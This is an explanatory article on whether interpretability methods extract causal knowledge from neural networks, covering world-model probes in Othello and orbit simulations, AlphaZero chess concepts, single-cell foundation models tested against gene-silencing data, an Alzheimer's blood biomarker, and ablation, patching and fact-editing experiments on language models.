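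The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler world, where a counter moves along a line with five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers tossed a coin to label each position 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and asked it to label new ones. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If m_D is the network after training on dataset D, and x and x′ are two random sequences, the two scores are

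R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | different states).

The first score is high if the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. A network could get a perfect first score by giving every sequence the same label, but its second score would be poor. Because two different positions get the same coin-toss result half the time, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

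They did the same for Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of pieces. The table compares networks that had first learned to predict moves with identical networks that had not. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| World and network | Top predicted moves that are legal | Treats same states alike: without and with earlier training | Separates different states: without and with earlier training |
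|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 100% | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 100% | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Othello, LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves helped somewhat on the line, but neither network reached a perfect score, even in a world with five positions. On Othello, the transformer became worse at telling boards apart.

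The orbit network also did badly. When the researchers trained it on simple functions of the state, it gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar ones. They then trained it to output the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's outputs followed. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all.

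A light planet's mass has almost no influence on its path, so no network could infer the mass, or the whole force law, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two correct force values from each test system in the training data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known states recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the examples contained enough information. In another version, the two bodies had comparable masses, and the network's force law was still nonsense.

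### What the networks learned instead

The Othello results suggest that a network can predict legal moves without knowing the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently exactly the same as those on the real one. On the probe, the transformer also scored lower at separating boards that allowed the same moves (0.46) than boards that allowed different ones (0.63).

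The networks may still have represented the board. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier experiment in which researchers found a representation of the board in the activations of an Othello network. When the researchers altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even if that board could not occur in a real game. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, a transformer that had learned to predict moves was much better at learning to identify which player had more pieces (96% correct, compared with 75% for one that had not). The test with coin-toss labels is harsher because every difference between two boards counts equally. So a network can use an internal board to predict moves and still rely on something cruder when generalising to a new task.

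### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed and made three changes to its training.

The first concerned the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other pair, so the network had to learn from examples which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

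This change let small errors accumulate as the network predicted one position after another, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With this noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using bins at every dataset size.

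Even so, Newton's law appeared clearly only after the third change, which limited the network to the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM(rₜ/|rₜ|³)Δt²,

where rₜ is the planet's position measured from the sun, M the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the past, so it has to calculate something like this pull. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse in the activations. The table shows the share of variation that the best probe accounted for.

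| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The architecture was therefore capable of representing forces. When given a long history, the network instead fitted an ellipse, which was another good way to predict the same orbits. It also predicted more accurately than the network given two positions, because averaging over many past points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the one that represented forces less precisely.

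The result is limited in scope. GM was the same for every orbit in these simulations, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun. The mass of an unknown star can't be worked out from two positions, so the same restriction would not work there without further changes. Liu and colleagues also knew that Newton's law depends only on the recent past, and they knew which quantities to look for. They point out that their network represents the force but doesn't output an equation. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system could still try different lengths of history, but would have no known formula to check the resulting networks against.

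In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that interpretability research explains the model, so if the model hasn't learned the mechanisms of the world, no method can extract them afterwards. They draw this lesson from the orbit experiments and from similarly disappointing results with models of single cells. They want training itself to encourage networks to organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms.

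### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People have nevertheless learned something new by studying the inside of a network that nobody designed to teach them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

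AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for an internal feature, here a direction v, that was more strongly present along the preferred line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

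Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. For each one, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because positions in human games could account for them about as well as positions in AlphaZero's games.

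Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Without being told what the concepts were, they solved puzzles based on them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

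Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With four participants and no control group, this is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, though AlphaZero evaluates chess moves very well.

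In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose the game. This knowledge is causal because it concerns what happens if a player makes one move instead of another, and anyone with a chess engine can test it by playing out both lines.

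### Is self-play a form of experiment?

One possible explanation for AlphaZero's success is that self-play is a long series of experiments. AlphaZero selects its own moves and trains on the results, and its search compares different moves from the same position. Records of human games are more like hospital records, because people chose each action to suit the situation. Strong players usually sacrifice a queen only when they have seen that it works, so someone who only counted results would wrongly conclude that queen sacrifices are a good idea in general.

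Fixed rules alone can't explain the success, because planets and Othello pieces obey fixed rules too. The orbit network saw millions of solar systems, but none in which somebody had pushed a planet. But fixed rules do matter for using the knowledge, because a plan that works for AlphaZero works for a grandmaster for the same reasons.

Some evidence for the explanation comes from a chess transformer that learned by prediction instead of self-play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that it plays standard chess at grandmaster level but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. They trained probes for six strategic concepts, and the accuracy of the probe for knights on strong outposts fell from 84% in standard positions to 72% in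 Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Some of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions. The Chess960 collection also had only 240 positions. The researchers didn't test AlphaZero the same way, so the results can't show that self-play would have prevented the drop. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a transformer of the same size consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. Prediction can evidently teach a network rules that hold beyond its training examples.

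A learner can also gain causal knowledge from experiments that another agent performs. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained only to imitate records of an expert program's actions. In each round, the expert faced a new causal graph with five variables. It set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In these records, variable D never influenced variable E. When the network later acted for itself on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, it discovered the connection by experimenting and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched rules based on correlations.

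Language models may learn causal strategies in a similar way, since people write about experiments and explain their results. Lampinen and colleagues gave a few examples of experiments with explanations to a language model trained only to predict the next word, and it could apply the strategy to new cases. In a related task, verbal explanations helped networks generalise correctly even when the true cause and a misleading cue had always occurred together in training.

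So the self-play explanation is roughly right about experiments, but the learner doesn't have to carry them out during training. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the records marked which variable the expert had set, and the network could intervene when tested. It failed when it could only observe. The expert also worked through the variables in a fixed order, so no hidden condition influenced which one it set. Hospital records also contain millions of interventions, but a network that imitates them inherits the confounding in the doctors' choices.

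## Reading models of cells and blood samples for biological causes

Biologists can switch off a single gene in living cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. They have done this for thousands of genes, so anyone who infers causes from a model of the cell can check them against real interventions. The models learn mostly from unaltered cells.

A heart cell and a nerve cell have nearly the same genes but use them to different degrees. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, and laboratories can count these copies in one cell at a time. This count is called the gene's expression. Some genes make proteins, called transcription factors, that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A map of which gene regulates which would be a causal graph of the cell. Drug developers would like one because a disease can change the expression of hundreds of genes, and many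 of those changes are only consequences of the disease.

Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced Geneformer in *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*. It is a single-cell foundation model, a network that is trained on a very large collection of cells and that other researchers can adapt to their own tasks. It receives each cell as a list of genes, ordered by how active each gene is compared with its usual level. The researchers trained it on 27.4 million human cells by hiding 15% of the genes on each list and having the network predict them from the rest. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (2026) describes a successor trained on about 104 million cells. The other widely used model, scGPT, receives each gene together with its expression level and also learns by filling in hidden values.

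This training rewards the use of any correlation between genes, even one that comes only from a shared regulator.

### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Both models contain many attention heads. For every pair of genes in a cell, each head calculates how much to draw on one gene when processing the other. This gives a gene-by-gene table that looks a lot like a map of gene regulation. To get one map, researchers average the tables over many cells and often over all the heads, as *scPRINT* (2025) does with Geneformer. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a 2026 review, describes both models as inferring regulatory relationships through attention. Theodoris and colleagues had encouraged this reading. They found that 20% of Geneformer's heads attended significantly more to transcription factors than to other genes, and concluded that the attention weights encode the hierarchy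 of the gene network.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested the maps against gene-silencing experiments. In the main dataset, biologists had silenced 2,024 genes across more than 640,000 cells from a leukaemia cell line. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with it, then checked whether the genes near the top were the ones whose expression had changed. Kendiukhov also ranked the genes by simpler measures for comparison, and repeated the test on cells from the retina. The table gives the AUROCs.

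| Basis of the ranking | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the gene and the silenced gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the gene and the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's own expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average expression and dropout rate together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Gain from adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

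The dropout rate is the share of cells in which the laboratory detects no copies of the gene. In the leukaemia cells, attention from a network trained on millions of cells did no better than a correlation that is easy to calculate from one dataset. Kendiukhov had chosen the network layer in advance, using separate data from brain tissue. The best of the 18 layers scored 0.743, still far below the score for variance.

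A ranking by variance is the same whichever gene the biologists silence, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It does well because some genes react visibly to almost any disturbance. Adding attention to the three simple measures did not improve the predictions, although the test used 559,720 pairs of genes, enough to detect a gain of 0.005.

To check that the method could detect regulation at all, Kendiukhov ran it on simulated cells with known regulatory links. There, adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. This test was easier than the one on real data because the simulation first removed the differences in variance between genes, which left much more for the pair scores to explain.

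In the retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, with an AUROC of 0.747 against 0.658 over more than a thousand silenced genes. This is the best evidence in favour of the maps, but it doesn't support a causal reading. When Kendiukhov compared the genes that had changed with unchanged genes of similar variance, average expression and dropout rate, the AUROC fell to 0.568 for attention and 0.561 for correlation. So attention had done better mainly because it was better at picking out easily disturbed genes. In another set of experiments on leukaemia cells, which activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

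### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

An average over all heads could hide a few that do track regulation. Kendiukhov therefore ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one's attention matched TRRUST, a database of regulatory links that researchers have established by experiment. If predicting the effects of silencing depended on the top heads, switching them off should have lowered the AUROC.

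| Heads switched off | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Best 5 | 0.704 |
| Best 20 | 0.703 |
| Best 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |
| Worst 5 | 0.706 |

Only switching off the random heads caused a significant loss, and it was small. Switching off the top heads changed the network's outputs 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads, so the top heads matter for something, but apparently not for this task.

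Kendiukhov also reports that removing all heads in layer 14, or other processing steps in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704. These results may be less informative than they look, because the baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If the scores after each removal still came from that layer's attention, removing later steps could not have changed them.

The test on scGPT used a different measure, the recovery of known regulatory links. Switching off the top 20 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells, compared with average drops of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 for 20 random heads. These differences were well within the variation between random sets of heads.

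The February 2026 preprint of Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* concluded that attention does not capture the causal signal that people read into it. The version published in July is more cautious. It reports that attention in layer 13 ranked direct targets above other genes for nine transcription factors with enough known targets, with an average AUROC of 0.654 and better-than-chance results for all nine. Attention in the later layers also kept nearly all of its ability to find known links after Kendiukhov controlled for correlation between the genes, so co-expression alone does not explain that ability.

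The two findings are compatible because a real regulatory link can have little effect. If a cell compensates for the loss of a regulator, silencing that regulator changes hardly anything. Attention may therefore give biologists some help in listing possible links to investigate, but it adds nothing to the three simple measures for predicting the effects of silencing a gene. Kendiukhov proposes sorting cells into similar groups before scoring pairs of genes. This made the recovery of known links up to 1.85 times as good but did not help predict the effects of silencing.

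Attention can also disagree with other measures of what a model relies on. In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a 2026 study of blood samples with a different kind of network, the top 20 genes by attention included none of the top 20 by SHAP or by permutation importance, which measures how much scrambling a feature reduces accuracy.

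### Simulated gene deletion

Theodoris and colleagues also used Geneformer in a way that looks more like an experiment. The network turns each gene on a cell's list into 256 numbers, and averaging these over all the genes gives the cell a position. To simulate deleting a gene, they took it off the list, ran the network again and measured how far the cell's position moved. To simulate activating a gene, they moved it to the front.

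To look for drug targets, the researchers trained the network further to classify heart muscle cells as coming from healthy hearts or from hearts with one of two kinds of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Then they deleted genes from the diseased cells' gene lists to find deletions that moved those cells towards the healthy ones.

Several of the model's predictions agreed with earlier experiments. Simulated deletion of GATA4, a gene involved in congenital heart disease, had a larger effect on the genes it regulates directly than on those it affects indirectly. GATA4 works with another gene, TBX5, and simulated deletion of both had a larger effect on their shared targets than the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

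The team also tested some new predictions on small pieces of heart tissue grown from stem cells. Geneformer had ranked TEAD4, which nobody had linked to heart disease, among the genes whose loss would most affect heart muscle cells. When the researchers knocked out TEAD4, the tissue contracted with significantly less force for its size. To test possible treatments, they used tissue with a mutation in the gene for titin, the most common genetic cause of one of the two cardiomyopathies. Knocking out either of two predicted targets, GSN or PLN, significantly improved the tissue's contraction.

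These are sound causal findings about the three genes, because the researchers removed them from real tissue, but they are weaker evidence about the method that picked the genes. The team also knocked out two other predicted targets, ESRRG and HMGB1, but reported improvements only for GSN and PLN. Biologists already knew that the PLN protein restrains heart muscle contraction. The team compared the knockouts with control-treated tissue, not with knockouts of genes chosen at random or by a simpler method, so the experiment can't show how much Geneformer improved the odds of finding a useful target.

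The simulation can also make an effect of a disease look like a cause, and a few successes can't rule this out. Deleting a gene from the list changes only the network's input, like unticking the box for stained fingers. If a disease activates a gene, deleting that gene makes the list more like a healthy cell's, so the simulated cell moves towards the healthy ones whether or not the gene does harm.

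*Mouse-Geneformer* (2025) contains a likely example. Both the original Geneformer and a version trained on mouse data predicted that deleting the gene NPPB would return heart cells damaged by a heart attack to a more normal state. NPPB codes for a hormone that the heart releases when it is under strain. Doctors measure this hormone in the blood to diagnose heart failure, but it also relieves the heart by widening blood vessels and helping the kidneys remove salt, so silencing the gene could well make a patient worse. *Mouse-Geneformer* cites the agreement with expression data from damaged and normal hearts as evidence that the simulations work, but those data would agree just as well if NPPB were only a sign of the damage.

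Other researchers have started using simulated changes to judge which genes drive a disease. *Identification and experimental validation of CCL26 as a core comorbid gene* (2026), for example, used Geneformer to simulate higher expression of candidate genes for eczema and allergic asthma and measured how far this moved cells towards the diseased state. *Reversing the pipeline* (2026), a review of heart research, advises treating the output of such models as hypotheses.

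### Comparison with simple baselines

Models of this kind can also predict how every gene's expression will change after an intervention. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple alternatives.

One test used experiments that activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. The crude alternative simply adds the two separate effects:

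ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the expression levels after activating gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the level in untreated cells. If activating A raises some gene by two units and activating B raises it by one, the prediction for both is a rise of three. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum can't predict cases where two genes have an unexpected effect together, which are the main reason for wanting a cleverer model. But at finding those cases, none of the models beat a baseline that always predicts no change at all.

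The other test was to predict the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. The crude alternative was to always predict the average expression over all the training experiments, and none of the deep learning models consistently did better. Geneformer was not designed for these predictions, and the researchers had to add a step that converted its internal numbers into expression levels. Even with scGPT, which was designed for them, the predicted expression of most genes didn't depend on which gene had been altered.

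Always predicting the average doesn't help choose a drug target, because it gives the same answer for every candidate. It scores well because much of the response is common to many interventions, which is also why variance scored well in Kendiukhov's test. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what any particular gene does.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also built a simple linear model,

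Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

in which Y holds the expression levels, each row of G describes a gene whose expression they measured, each row of P describes a gene that the experimenters altered, W links the two descriptions, and b is the average. The descriptions can come from different sources. With gene descriptions taken from scGPT or from a similar model, scFoundation, the linear model beat the average, but not consistently the version that used only the training data. With descriptions of the altered genes taken from silencing experiments on a different type of cell, it consistently beat everything else. So data from interventions helped more than observations of millions of undisturbed cells, which fits the evidence from self-play and from records of experiments in the previous section.

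The comparison covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines of a kind that Theodoris and colleagues had left out of Geneformer's training because of their many mutations. But other studies have reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as scGPT and two other methods on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

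*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, considers the question unsettled, citing several newer comparisons that found measures on which foundation models do better. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. For finding drug targets, a suitable measure would reward a model for distinguishing one gene's effects from another's.

### Attributions in cells with a known gene network

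Attention is only one step in a neural network's calculation, so the attention maps may have failed because researchers were reading the wrong part of the model. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) instead calculated attributions by tracing an output back through every layer to the inputs. Nobody knows the complete gene network of a real cell, so they simulated cells with 128 genes and a gene network they had designed themselves. They trained scGPT on these cells, along with a second neural network that predicts the effect of altering a gene.

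The hard part is distinguishing a gene's direct targets from the genes it affects only through others. The researchers imagined an analyst who looks at the six genes that change most after each intervention and knows which of them are direct targets. The attributions found these targets much better than picking at random did, and much better than mixing up which result belonged to which intervention.

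A stricter comparison used networks that were rewired at random but kept each gene's number of regulators and targets. The attributions did not match the true network significantly better than they matched these rewired ones. They had picked out genes that change a lot, but not the ones that the altered gene regulates directly. An analyst who had made only the easier comparisons would have reported discovering a regulatory network.

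When the researchers used the whole true network for the comparison, one type of attribution found direct targets modestly better than in the rewired networks, but it could not recover whether a gene raises or lowers its target. The attributions were more useful for checking the model. Predictions tended to be better when a larger share of the attribution went to the input that specifies the intervention (correlation of 0.90), which could help users decide which predictions to trust.

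### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Reading biological models can still be fruitful, despite the results for cell models. Posner and colleagues mention that sparse autoencoders have recovered known concepts from models of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules bind. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported a concept new to its field. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, had examined Pleiades, a model built by the biology company Prima Mente.

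When cells die, they release pieces of DNA into the blood. The model Pleiades was trained on these fragments and on DNA from inside cells. It learned to predict the DNA's sequence and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The classifier's training data came from 81 people at Oxford, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. The patients and healthy participants were similar in age and sex.

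Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation. Probes showed that the network's activations contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length. To find out which the classifier uses, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and traced the classifier's output back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

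Goodfire next tested whether fragment length would be enough without the network. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of DNA, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. It then fitted a logistic regression to those 11 and tested it on 25 people from another study. The table compares this model with others built in the same way from other measures.

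| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated type of cell that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 25 people. If 12 of them had the disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The interval for fragment length excludes chance performance, but it overlaps so much with the interval for methylation that their order could change in a larger study.

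The main caveat, which Goodfire acknowledges, is that its methods show which features drive the model's predictions, but fragment length may predict the disease either because it tracks the illness or because it correlates with confounders. One possible confounder is sample handling. White blood cells that burst while a sample is waiting release long pieces of DNA, so fragment length would differ between the groups if a clinic processed patients' samples faster or slower than those of healthy volunteers. The separate test set gives some protection because its samples came from a different study, but both studies could have the same difference in handling. The classifier performed no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which could mean that it detects something specific to Alzheimer's disease or that the Parkinson's samples lacked the same confounder.

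### Markers and treatment targets

If larger studies confirm the finding, fragment length would be a marker, a measurement that helps doctors detect Alzheimer's disease. It would be useful for detection whether short fragments cause the disease, result from it or share a cause with it, as long as the association also holds at other clinics.

By contrast, changing a treatment target has to change the disease. The fragments are debris from dead cells, and removing the short ones from a patient's blood would presumably do nothing for the brain. Similarly, HDL cholesterol remained useful for estimating risk after the drugs that raised it failed.

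A good drug target can also be a poor marker of disease risk. Statins prevent heart attacks by blocking an enzyme in the liver, but doctors don't measure that enzyme to estimate a patient's risk. Searching the features that a predictive model relies on would probably miss the enzyme, because this tends to find measurements that differ clearly between sick and healthy people, which are often consequences of the disease.

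Markers can still help researchers look for targets. The 11 measures came from regions of DNA associated with both brain and immune cells, and some of these regions are near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire says further research must establish whether the regions control those genes and whether they help cause the disease.

When Goodfire published the finding, it said validation in larger groups was underway. According to the trade publication GEN, a clinical study at 15 sites in Britain is using Pleiades to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Good results would support using Pleiades as a test, but they wouldn't show that fragment length explains its accuracy. Prima Mente also wants to design drugs and is building a separate model to find targets in microglia, the brain's immune cells. For those targets, a blood test's accuracy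 can't replace experiments like the ones on TEAD4 and PLN, in which researchers change the gene and see what happens to the tissue.

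## Changing a model on the basis of what is found inside it

Engineers who study a neural network have an advantage over biologists because they can alter any activation, run the network again on exactly the same input and see what changes. But they can still repeat the mistake of the soap campaign. They find an internal feature that correlates with some behaviour, remove or amplify it, and the behaviour stays the same or something else breaks.

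Suppose a language model refuses dangerous requests, and a probe can predict the refusals from a group of activations halfway through the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that earlier layers may represent something else that affects both these activations and the refusals. For instance, an early layer might detect that a request mentions weapons. That information could reach the activations the probe reads and, by a separate route, the part of the network that produces refusals. The mention of weapons would then be a common cause of both, as smoking was in the example of stained fingers. The probe would be very accurate, but erasing what it reads would not prevent any refusals.

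A probe shows that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, someone has to intervene.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, researchers switch off part of the network and see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might save the activations from a run on "The capital of France is" and copy some of them into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations were enough to change it.

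The two experiments can give opposite impressions of the same component. For example, components A and B of a network might both normally carry the information needed for an answer, while neither carries it in the corrupted run.

| How the network works | Switch off A in a normal run | Copy A into a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | The answer stays right | The answer becomes right |
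| The network needs both | The answer becomes wrong | The answer stays wrong |

If B can replace A, ablating A has no effect, even though A contributes to the answer whenever it is present. A successful patch doesn't show that the network depends on A, because B might have produced the same answer without it. Joshi and colleagues therefore support a recommendation to run both kinds of test.

Both can also create activations that never occur naturally. If later layers always receive a value between 4 and 6 from some component, setting that value to zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to the information the component carried. Comparing the result with the effect of removing other, similarly active components helps separate general disruption from a specific effect.

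### Visible patterns in latent reasoning

Most language models that reason do so in words, which people can read. Latent reasoning models instead feed their activations back into themselves for several steps before they answer. Researchers have looked for readable patterns in these "latent thoughts" and found some. In a model called Coconut, the thoughts seemed to represent several routes through a graph and gradually narrow to the right one. In another, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem.

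In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in models without the mechanism that supposedly produced them. One control, Pause, has the same training schedule as Coconut but uses fixed filler positions in place of thoughts that feed into each other. Pause showed the same gradual narrowing on the graph task, and on arithmetic its activations matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

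They then removed the thoughts altogether. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without them.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

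Coconut's apparent search through the graph was the more striking pattern, but Coconut did just as well without it. The ablation alone doesn't show whether the thoughts were a redundant copy of something in the prompt. The researchers also tried patching, in which they copied thoughts from a run on one graph question into a run on another, and recovered none of the first run's output. If the thoughts had been sufficient, as in the first row of the earlier table, patching should have recovered that output. On arithmetic, however, copying all of Coconut's thoughts together recovered more than copying any part of the prompt.

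Removing the thoughts also puts a network in an unfamiliar situation, so part of ordinary Coconut's fall to 7.7% on arithmetic may come from a lack of training in answering without them. The version with the mixed schedule, which was trained on different stages throughout, improved when its thoughts were removed.

Aswal and colleagues found the directions in Coconut's thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, and multiplied the activations along them by up to 100. On the graph task, removing these directions did no harm, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. An engineer who had tried only amplification would have thought the model relied on these directions to solve the task. The researchers conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and caution that such interventions can push a model outside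 its normal range.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If a language model has learned something false or outdated, it seems sensible to find where the model stores it and change it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

To locate a fact, they used a form of patching called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one place in the network and calculate

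tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

A large effect means that the restored activations carry the fact. In practice, the researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

Hase and colleagues edited facts with methods such as ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers had picked layer 6 because causal tracing pointed to the early and middle layers on average. But for many of the 652 facts they examined, Hase and colleagues found that tracing pointed to other layers.

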